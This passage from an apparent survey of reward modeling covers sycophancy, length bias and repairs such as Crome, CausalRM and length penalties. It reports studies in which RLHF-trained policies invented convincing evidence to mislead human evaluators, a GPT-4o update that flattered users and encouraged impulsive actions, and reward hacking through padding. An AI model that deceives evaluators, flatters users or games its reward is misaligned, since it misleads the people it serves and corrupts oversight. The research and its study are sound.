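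The two graphs predict different results when people compare the optimized policy's answers with the reference policy's. In the earlier worked example, one unit of padding raises the score by 0.3 and, under both graphs, lowers true value by 0.2. Suppose labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model and see the same answer with and without that unit. If padding only correlates with true value and doesn't itself sway labelers, they choose the padded version with probability $\sigma(-0.2)$, or 45 percent. If padding also impresses them as much as half a point of true value would, the probability is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57 percent.

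With enough of these comparisons, a new reward model would learn to subtract 0.2 for each unit of padding if padding only accompanies quality, but to add 0.3, as the old model did, if padding sways the labelers. In the second case, more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the labelers' mistake, because the labels correctly record what people chose.

Some features both accompany good answers and sway labelers, and a feature that people like may also be useful. When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated the jargon in answers, people often rejected versions that reward models scored higher, so jargon seems to accompany good answers rather than sway labelers. Lists did better with both people and reward models, but they may sway readers or may really help them. We can't tell which from approval alone, so the clearest evidence of swaying comes from questions with known answers.

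### Do people prefer agreement?

Most research on swaying features concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3 percent of held-out judgments, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

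The regression is weak evidence that agreement sways people. GPT-4's descriptions contain errors, and if GPT-4 measures truthfulness imprecisely, agreement can get a positive weight only because it correlates with truthfulness. The same thing happened with length when thoroughness was hard to measure.

Sharma and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the correct answers were known in advance. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot at the time, scored the persuasive answer above the bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it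 scored the persuasive answer higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The crowd workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had no belief of their own to defend. Persuasive writing probably swayed them more than agreement itself did.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling with up to 32 draws reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, while reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference optimization can't be its only source.

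In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate agreement that the user's claim deserves from agreement that it doesn't. They used a language model to grade answers in three datasets of human preferences. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

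| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it occurs where the user is right and agreement accompanies a good answer. A reward model trained on those cases could still learn to reward agreement in general, including with false claims, though fresh labels on such claims could correct this. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims looks more like agreement swaying the labelers, because the voters themselves favored validation. But the two answers in a pair usually came from different language models and differed in many other ways, which could also explain the votes.

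Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets partly to who was asked and how. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. "Fresh labels" from a different group, or collected under different instructions, can therefore differ from additional labels collected from the same group under the same instructions.

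### Approval and errors after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* compares correctness and human approval before and after training, using 250 questions per task. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests.

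The researchers trained one question-answering policy on a reward model fitted to human evaluations of similar arguments, and another on a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments.

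| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only cases where the models before and after training were both wrong. Each question had two options, so both models argued for the same wrong answer, and only their arguments could explain the difference in approval. After training, the policies invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. People evaluating the programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work than on the original's (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness does not explain their errors.

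Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that major bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The question-answering reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to determine the answer in nearly nine in ten cases. In those cases, it could raise its reward only by sounding right. When the critics reran the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passage, training raised correctness substantially. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who lack the time to check a long text.

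The critics did not repeat the human study, and their objection does not affect its main observation that some wrong arguments persuade people far more often than others. But the objection undermines the inference that ordinary preference training tends to produce persuasive wrong arguments. The programming result is less affected, although about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

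### When optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which optimization makes a policy agree more. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. At the KL-penalized optimum, the rate of agreement is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the reference policy's rate gives

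$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\ e^{r/\beta}\big) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where $p$ is the reference policy's rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ among its agreeing and non-agreeing answers. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. If the reference policy almost never endorses the belief, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and a modest reward gap changes little.

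With a strong penalty, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which group has the higher average reward. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can determine the direction. Suppose 30 percent of the reference policy's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Nine tenths of the agreeing answers score 0 and one tenth score 3, for an average of 0.3, while every correction scores 0.5. At $\beta = 10$, agreement falls to 29.7 percent. At $\beta = 1$, it rises to 43 percent.

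Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labelers correctly and data are unlimited, the gap in mean reward equals the log-odds that labelers choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. This average can be negative even if labelers choose agreement more often than not. Suppose they choose it 60 percent of the time in nine pairs, and 1 percent of the time in a tenth pair with an excellent correction. They choose it 54 percent of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09, so the correcting answers have the higher mean reward.

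To see how often a harmful gap occurs, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-$n$ sampling produced more sycophancy as $n$ grew, and on the others it produced less. The experiment confirms the predicted direction, but the researchers told the model which kind of answer to give, so the figures don't show how often it would give either kind without being told to.

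Their proposed correction finds the policy closest to the unconstrained optimum, in KL divergence, among those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. Training for that policy amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer:

$$r_{\mathrm{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

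In the example with $\beta = 1$, a penalty of 0.57 returns agreement to 30 percent. A developer could also use one penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which would keep the average agreement rate from rising.

Shapira and colleagues have not tested this correction in training. It keeps agreement from increasing but does not remove the agreement already present. It also requires a way to detect agreement and knowledge of which beliefs are false. A policy optimized against the detector might learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, for instance by mentioning only facts that support it.

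They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. If so, independent labelers would help, but more labels from the same people would not. Replacing labelers with language models doesn't guarantee less sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against automated judges whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to suppress those values. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect.

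### Agreement in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion. They then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often each model favored that answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
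|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

An ideal reward model would have 0 percent in the first column and 100 percent in the second. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, is about equally likely to favor the suggestion whether it is right or wrong. The newer models distinguish the two much better, but even the best favors a wrong suggestion in almost a quarter of the cases where it identifies the right answer without one.

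Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in each model's activations that corresponds to agreement. Similar edits had reduced biases toward length and confident wording. For agreement, the edit could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without side effects, such as reducing support for right ones.

No people took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether agreement sways them. A reward model could have learned to favor users' suggestions because users in its training data were usually right. In that case, labelers who recognized the wrong answers could correct it.

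### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory.

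Before the release, a small group of users tried the update in a comparison with the existing model, and the results suggested they liked it. Standard evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval.

This matches the swaying graph's prediction, since people judged the new policy's own answers and their approval did not fall while its behavior got worse by OpenAI's standard. The match is loose because users may have approved of other improvements in the same update. Evidence from elsewhere also makes swaying plausible. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted sycophantic models more.

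The cause is less certain. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part" and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish results from training with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't separate that signal's effect from those of the other changes. Thumbs ratings differ from the paired comparisons used in ordinary reward modeling, because users rate answers to their own questions and seldom see an alternative.

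After two days of wider use, including further user feedback, OpenAI was convinced that something was wrong. People may like a flattering answer when they read it but come to dislike the model after many such answers. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help only if users eventually noticed the problem.

### The labeler's state

Whatever affects a labeler at the time of a comparison can also affect the judgment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, for example more emotionally validating ones. They let the Bradley–Terry scores depend on the labeler's state $s$, so that the data reflect an average over states:

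$$\bar P(y \succ y') = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\sigma\big(r(y \mid s) - r(y' \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Suppose rested labelers choose a reassuring answer over a more accurate one 40 percent of the time, and exhausted labelers do so 70 percent of the time. If exhausted labelers supply four fifths of the labels, the reassuring answer wins 64 percent of comparisons, and collecting a million more labels under the same conditions would not change that figure. Labels from rested people would expose the problem, but checking whether labelers agree with one another would not, because shared working conditions can shift everyone's choices in the same direction.

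Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan to test it. They have no measurements of it in preference data, and most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who moderate harmful content, not people who compare chatbot answers.

### Is it causal Goodhart?

Developers want answers with true value, and they use labelers' approval as a proxy for it. Among ordinary answers, people tend to approve of the better ones. But a policy can raise approval directly by adding invented statistics to a wrong argument, which doesn't make the argument any more correct. This meets Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms it is metric manipulation, with the labeler's judgment as the metric. If the proxy is instead a feature that sways labelers, such as flattery, and the goal is approval, the effect is not causal Goodhart, because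 raising the feature does raise approval.

Not every case is causal Goodhart. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, best-of-n sampling made answers more sycophantic, but it only selects among answers the model has already generated, so the failure would not count as causal Goodhart under Garrabrant's sampling test. And if labelers preferred the worse answer to a certain kind of question from the start, their approval was never a good measure of quality for those questions, so no useful relationship broke down.

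*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups sycophancy with verbosity as surface traits that correlate with high scores but do not cause success at the task, and it puts manipulation of the evaluator in a separate class. This grouping obscures the difference that matters for relabeling, because verbosity may mislead only the reward model, while sycophancy may also sway the people whose labels would correct it.

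"Causal Goodhart" is a reasonable name for cases where a policy wins labelers' approval in a way that doesn't depend on true value, as long as the writer specifies that the failed proxy is the labelers' judgment. A developer who suspects this needs evidence of true value that doesn't come from those judgments, such as answers checked by a program or by experts with enough time.

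## Repairing a reward model that relies on a correlate

To stop rewarding length for its own sake, a reward model needs information about how an answer's value changes when only its length changes. Ordinary comparisons contain little of this information if longer answers are usually more thorough, and training an ensemble on the same comparisons adds none. A repair has to add the information through new comparisons or replace it with an assumption.

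### Pairs that differ in one attribute

The most direct repair is to train on pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute. In the earlier worked example, a reward model that could read only length gave it a weight of 0.3, although a unit of padding lowers true value by 0.2. Suppose a developer replaces a share $p$ of the ordinary pairs with pairs that differ only in padding, and that lengths differ equally in both kinds of pair. The fitted weight on length becomes

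$$0.3(1-p) - 0.2p = 0.3 - 0.5p,$$

which reaches zero when 60 percent of the pairs are altered ones. If the model also has a noisy reading of content, with an error variance of 1 and no effect from padding, one third is enough.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to pair answers with altered versions of them. The language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them, changing as little else as possible. The training label favors whichever version is better on that attribute.

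In Crome, Srivastava and colleagues take two existing answers, attach an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. For example, a long and a short explanation of photosynthesis are equally useless as answers to a question about tax law. A reward model that still prefers the long one is using something other than how well each one answers the question. Crome doesn't alter length or formatting directly because developers often don't know which correlates a reward model uses, and a rewrite meant to change only the style can change the content by accident.

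The training loss combines the two kinds of pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)\big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the experiments. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.81 if they differ by one point and 1.13 if they differ by two. Before training, the researchers discard constructed pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and with confidence.

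With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 79.1 to 85.5 percent. RRM, an earlier method that adds answers written for other prompts and labels them as the losers, reached 83.5 percent. In a version where the model reads both answers together, Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of meaning-preserving change, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

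Srivastava and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-$n$ sampling and had GPT-4 judge the selected responses. With 4 draws, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 28 percent of the time and the standard model's choice 14 percent of the time. With 32 draws, the figures were 45 and 22 percent. The gap widened because there were fewer ties. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so stronger selection did not change its advantage. The researchers did not train a policy against the reward model, so the results don't show whether Crome prevents padding.

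They also prove that, under idealized conditions, the error in the learned reward depends mainly on the number of attributes that matter and only logarithmically on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one relevant attribute, and that changing a relevant attribute never changes a spurious one. Length violates the second condition, since making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer. The improved answer is then also longer, so comparing it with the original provides no evidence against rewarding length.

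Tied pairs address this problem only partly. A reward model could give equal scores to all answers that ignore the question and still prefer longer ones among those that address it. Srivastava and colleagues also tested ties that cover this case, in which they rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but kept its original style. These ties did best on the meaning-preserving changes, though the rewrites did not match the content perfectly. Ties that used unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every variant with ties did better than training without them.

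Crome therefore supplies information about interventions, but what counts as an improvement depends on the language model. This helps if a feature such as flattery would sway human labelers, but does harm if the language model misjudges quality, for instance by treating jargon as a sign of expertise. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with a weaker model as the rewriter, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6 in the version where the reward model reads both answers together. People could check a sample of the pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their own rewrites.

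### Separating features inside the reward model

Yang and colleagues change the network and keep the ordinary preference data. A standard reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers $h$, from which a final layer computes the score. Their model, CausalRM, splits the information in $h$ between a "causal" part $z^c$ and a "non-causal" part $z^n$, and computes the score from $z^c$ alone. The training objective is

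$$\min_{\text{model}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ \ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 K_n - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

The terms work as follows:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for predicting labels from the scores.
- $K_c$ and $K_n$ are KL divergences that limit how much information $z^c$ and $z^n$ can hold.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing $h$ from both parts, so information missing from $z^c$ has to be in $z^n$.
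- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an *adversary*, a small extra network that tries to predict the labels from $z^n$. Training adjusts the adversary to lower this loss and the rest of the model to raise it.

This objective does not distinguish a cause from a correlate. If length predicts the labels, keeping it in $z^c$ lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$, and moving it to $z^n$ helps the adversary, so both terms favor treating length as causal. Only $K_c$ counters this, by penalizing information in $z^c$ that isn't needed to predict the labels. The method assumes that a compact summary sufficient to predict the labels will contain the causes and omit the correlates. This assumption is doubtful when the correlate is easier to detect than the cause. The adversarial model that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested had a similar limit and stopped helping once the data contained no mismatched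 examples.

But one of Yang and colleagues' experiments went much better than this argument predicts. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. A rule that picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would match 80 percent of the training labels. CausalRM's usual accuracy is 72.3 percent, so the objective strongly favors using the phrase. On test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, a standard reward model's accuracy fell 11.4 points to 59.2 percent, while CausalRM's fell only 1.7 points to 70.6 percent. The objective doesn't explain this success, so it is hard to predict when the method would fail.

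Yang and colleagues also used CausalRM to train a policy. It correctly answered 74.0 percent of mathematics problems similar to the training data, compared with 67.8 percent for a policy trained with a standard reward model. But a policy trained with GoalRM, a method that does not separate causal from non-causal information, reached 72.5 percent, so most of the improvement is available without the separation.

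### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer who can't construct altered pairs may be able to find existing behavior in which one feature appears without the other. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* was an early test of this idea in simple grid worlds. In three of its six tasks, an agent must reach a goal cell while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. If the agent in the recordings usually walks to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success. A reward model may then reward the agent for standing still anywhere.

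The method, called IMPEC, keeps a probability distribution over the reward model's parameters and has people rank the recording whose ranking would most reduce the uncertainty in that distribution. Suppose the distribution gives equal probability to two explanations, that people care about reaching the goal or that they care about calm water. Both predict a high rank for a recording that stops at the goal, so ranking it would not reduce the uncertainty. A recording that stops elsewhere would rank high under one explanation and low under the other, so a single reliable ranking could show which explanation is right.

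IMPEC then uses binary search to place the new recording in a ranked list. When the list already has 64 recordings, about six questions are enough to place another and derive its comparisons with all 64. The table shows the average true return and standard deviation over five runs for three of the tasks.

| Task | Standard method | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|
| Water, empty grid | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
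| Water, with lava | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |

The standard deviations are large because the standard method learned the right reward in some runs and the spurious one in others. IMPEC failed less often, but with only five runs per task, the evidence is modest. Two other methods that choose comparisons by their expected information were often indistinguishable from the standard one.

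Ranking also means that a single mistake can make many comparisons wrong. If a labeler wrongly places the best recording below the middle of a list of 64, at least 32 of the derived comparisons will be wrong. The researchers kept labeling noise low and acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to it.

For a chatbot, the useful comparisons would be between short, thorough answers and long, superficial ones. When length and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.9, the longer answer is the less thorough one in only 14 percent of random pairs, so choosing such pairs deliberately could make each label about seven times as likely to be informative. But selection can only draw on recorded behavior, so it requires some overlap in the data, whereas altered pairs can create that overlap.

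Developers can also ask labelers to give a reason for each preference, as Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, whose experiment swapped the colors of cubes, propose. A labeler who writes that the robot moved the larger cube has identified size as the relevant feature, even if size and color always coincide. This requires the reason to be accurate, which is doubtful when a feature sways people without their noticing.

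### Refitting to the policy's own answers

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w\,\ell], \qquad w = \frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

With *importance weighting*, a pair that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times as much. In each round of training, the developer trains the policy for a while, refits the reward model with the new weights, and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.

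The calculation requires the reference policy's probability for every labeled answer. The reference policy must also give a nonzero probability to every answer the new policy might produce. Language models meet this second condition in principle, since they give every text some probability. But a finite dataset will almost certainly lack any given answer whose probability is tiny, and weights can only be applied to answers in the dataset.

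In the worked example, if the policy adds $\delta$ units of padding to the average answer, the weights become so uneven that $N$ pairs are only as informative as about $N e^{-2\delta^2}$ equally weighted ones. With 100,000 pairs, that leaves the equivalent of about 13,500 after one unit of padding and 34 after two.

Even perfect weights could only reproduce the result of collecting new comparisons of the policy's own answers. Those comparisons still favor length if every answer has the same extra padding. Refitting helps when the policy's answers contain pairs that expose the mistake, and when the old data include similar pairs. Tien and colleagues had less success than one might expect, even with fresh labels on the robot's own behavior.

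Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries and judged it with a gold reward model. The model won 62.9 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries after ordinary training and 73.6 percent after three rounds with refitting. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, and the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

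The weights' contribution is less clear. To keep a few pairs from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into 1.014, so nearly all pairs counted almost equally. They also tested the other changes separately in a single run. Ordinary training won 59.6 percent of comparisons, the new KL reference alone won 67.5 percent, and the complete method won 68.6 percent after two rounds and 71.7 percent after three. Much of the improvement therefore came from allowing the policy to move further from its starting point. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty did not achieve the same result.

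### Subtracting length from the score

Many repairs leave the reward model as it is and subtract the unwanted feature from its score. Lamparth and colleagues analyze what happens next. They start with an *audit set*, a fixed collection of prompts and answers on which developers test the reward model, and approximate the score there as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(y) \approx g_1\phi_1(y) + g_2\phi_2(y) + \dots + g_K\phi_K(y).$$

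Here $\phi_1$ might be length and $\phi_2$ how confident the answer sounds, and least squares determines the weights $g$. Removing length *by projection* means using the new score

$$r'(y) = r(y) - g_1\phi_1(y).$$

Repeating the regression on the audit set now gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves every other weight unchanged. A check for length bias on that set must therefore pass, regardless of what happens when a policy is trained.

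Suppose the score is 0.3 times length plus 0.2 times confidence plus 0.5 times accuracy, and that only accuracy has true value. Let the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in the reference policy's answers, and let $\beta = 0.5$. At the KL-penalized optimum, removing the reward for length changes the average of feature $j$ by

$$-\frac{0.3}{0.5}\,\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\phi_j, \text{length}) = -0.6\,\mathrm{Corr}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\phi_j, \text{length}).$$

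Length falls by 0.6. Expressing doubt takes words, so suppose length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence. Average confidence then rises by 0.24, although its weight is still 0.2. This happens because the removed length reward had indirectly encouraged hedging. If length also has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, accuracy falls by 0.18.

Lamparth and colleagues call it *reward bias substitution* when a correction to one feature leads the policy to exploit another and true value does not improve. To test for it, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model, and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each with $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. The table compares the runs at $\lambda = 0$ with those at $\lambda = 8$.

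| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so the drop in accuracy was specific to TriviaQA's open questions. The policy's tendency to abandon an answer when the user disagreed did not change significantly either. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their values before training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

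The experiment is less conclusive about the mechanism. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so the policy may have lost accuracy mainly because it left out text that helped it answer, with overconfidence as a side effect. The researchers also chose a fixed penalty rather than calculating it from the reward model's reliance on length. Fein and colleagues had found that newer reward models, including this one, tend to undervalue long correct answers, an error that a length penalty would make worse.

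Length also correlates with other features. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore also favor agreement with users, although it did not noticeably do so in the training experiment.

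### What a fixed audit set cannot show

How a correction turns out depends on correlations in the reference policy's answers, which may differ from those in the audit set. The next table uses the same reward model and audit set as the example and changes only the reference policy.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
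|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.18 | Successful removal |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.24 | +0.18 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.24 | −0.18 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.18 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by 0.6 in all four cases, and every measurement on the audit set is identical across them. Lamparth and colleagues use this kind of construction to prove that no score computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish successful removal from substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true value of every answer in the set. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, measures of correlation and any combination of them, so it applies to benchmarks such as RewardBench.

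The proof requires the audit set to differ from what the reference policy writes. If a developer audits many of the reference policy's own answers to a prompt and knows their true values, they can predict the average true value at the exact optimum by reweighting those answers by $e^{r'/\beta}$. The prediction can still fail for a policy that learns to pad, because real training does more than reweight answers by their scores.

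Ranking accuracy also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$. Subtracting a feature usually changes the scale too, so a correction can appear to work simply because it weakens optimization.

A second theorem gives a test that is sufficient to identify the outcome correctly. The developer trains one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compares the average true value and the average of every other nuisance feature in the two policies' answers. The theorem follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes, but it shows what a developer needs to measure. The test requires a measure of true value and a complete list of nuisance features. With an incomplete list, it can rule out substitution only among the listed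 features.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They accept either best-of-$n$ sampling or a short run of reinforcement learning for this test. Only reinforcement learning is adequate for causal Goodhart, because best-of-$n$ sampling can't be used to find out what a policy would learn to add to its answers.

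### Re-testing published corrections

One of the corrections that Lamparth and colleagues re-tested was published by Huang and colleagues in 2025. It fits a smooth curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts that curve from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correction often made the length bias worse. The four newer reward models now favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them the correlation between score and length was stronger than before. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five models favored longer answers after the correction.

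Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, both with a score of 1, and a harder one has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, both with a score of 2. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but across all four answers the score rises by 0.4 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation but puts the shorter answer to each question 0.4 points ahead. Best-of-$n$ sampling would then pick the shorter answer every time.

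The effect on quality was mixed. With the corrected scores used for best-of-$n$ sampling, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model.

Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model. They had a language model lengthen correct answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then averaged the reward model's internal activations for each version and took the difference as the direction $p$ for verbosity, scaled to length 1. The corrected activation is

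$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which removes whatever part of $h$ lies along that direction. The direction comes from rewriting answers while keeping the question and the correctness of the answer fixed, so this repair uses some information about interventions.

It also did better under selection. The average strength of the correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on GSM8K. Length-adjusted win rates improved for four of the five reward models, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but average accuracy on a newer version of RewardBench fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the comparison with Huang and colleagues' method would be more convincing if another group repeated it.

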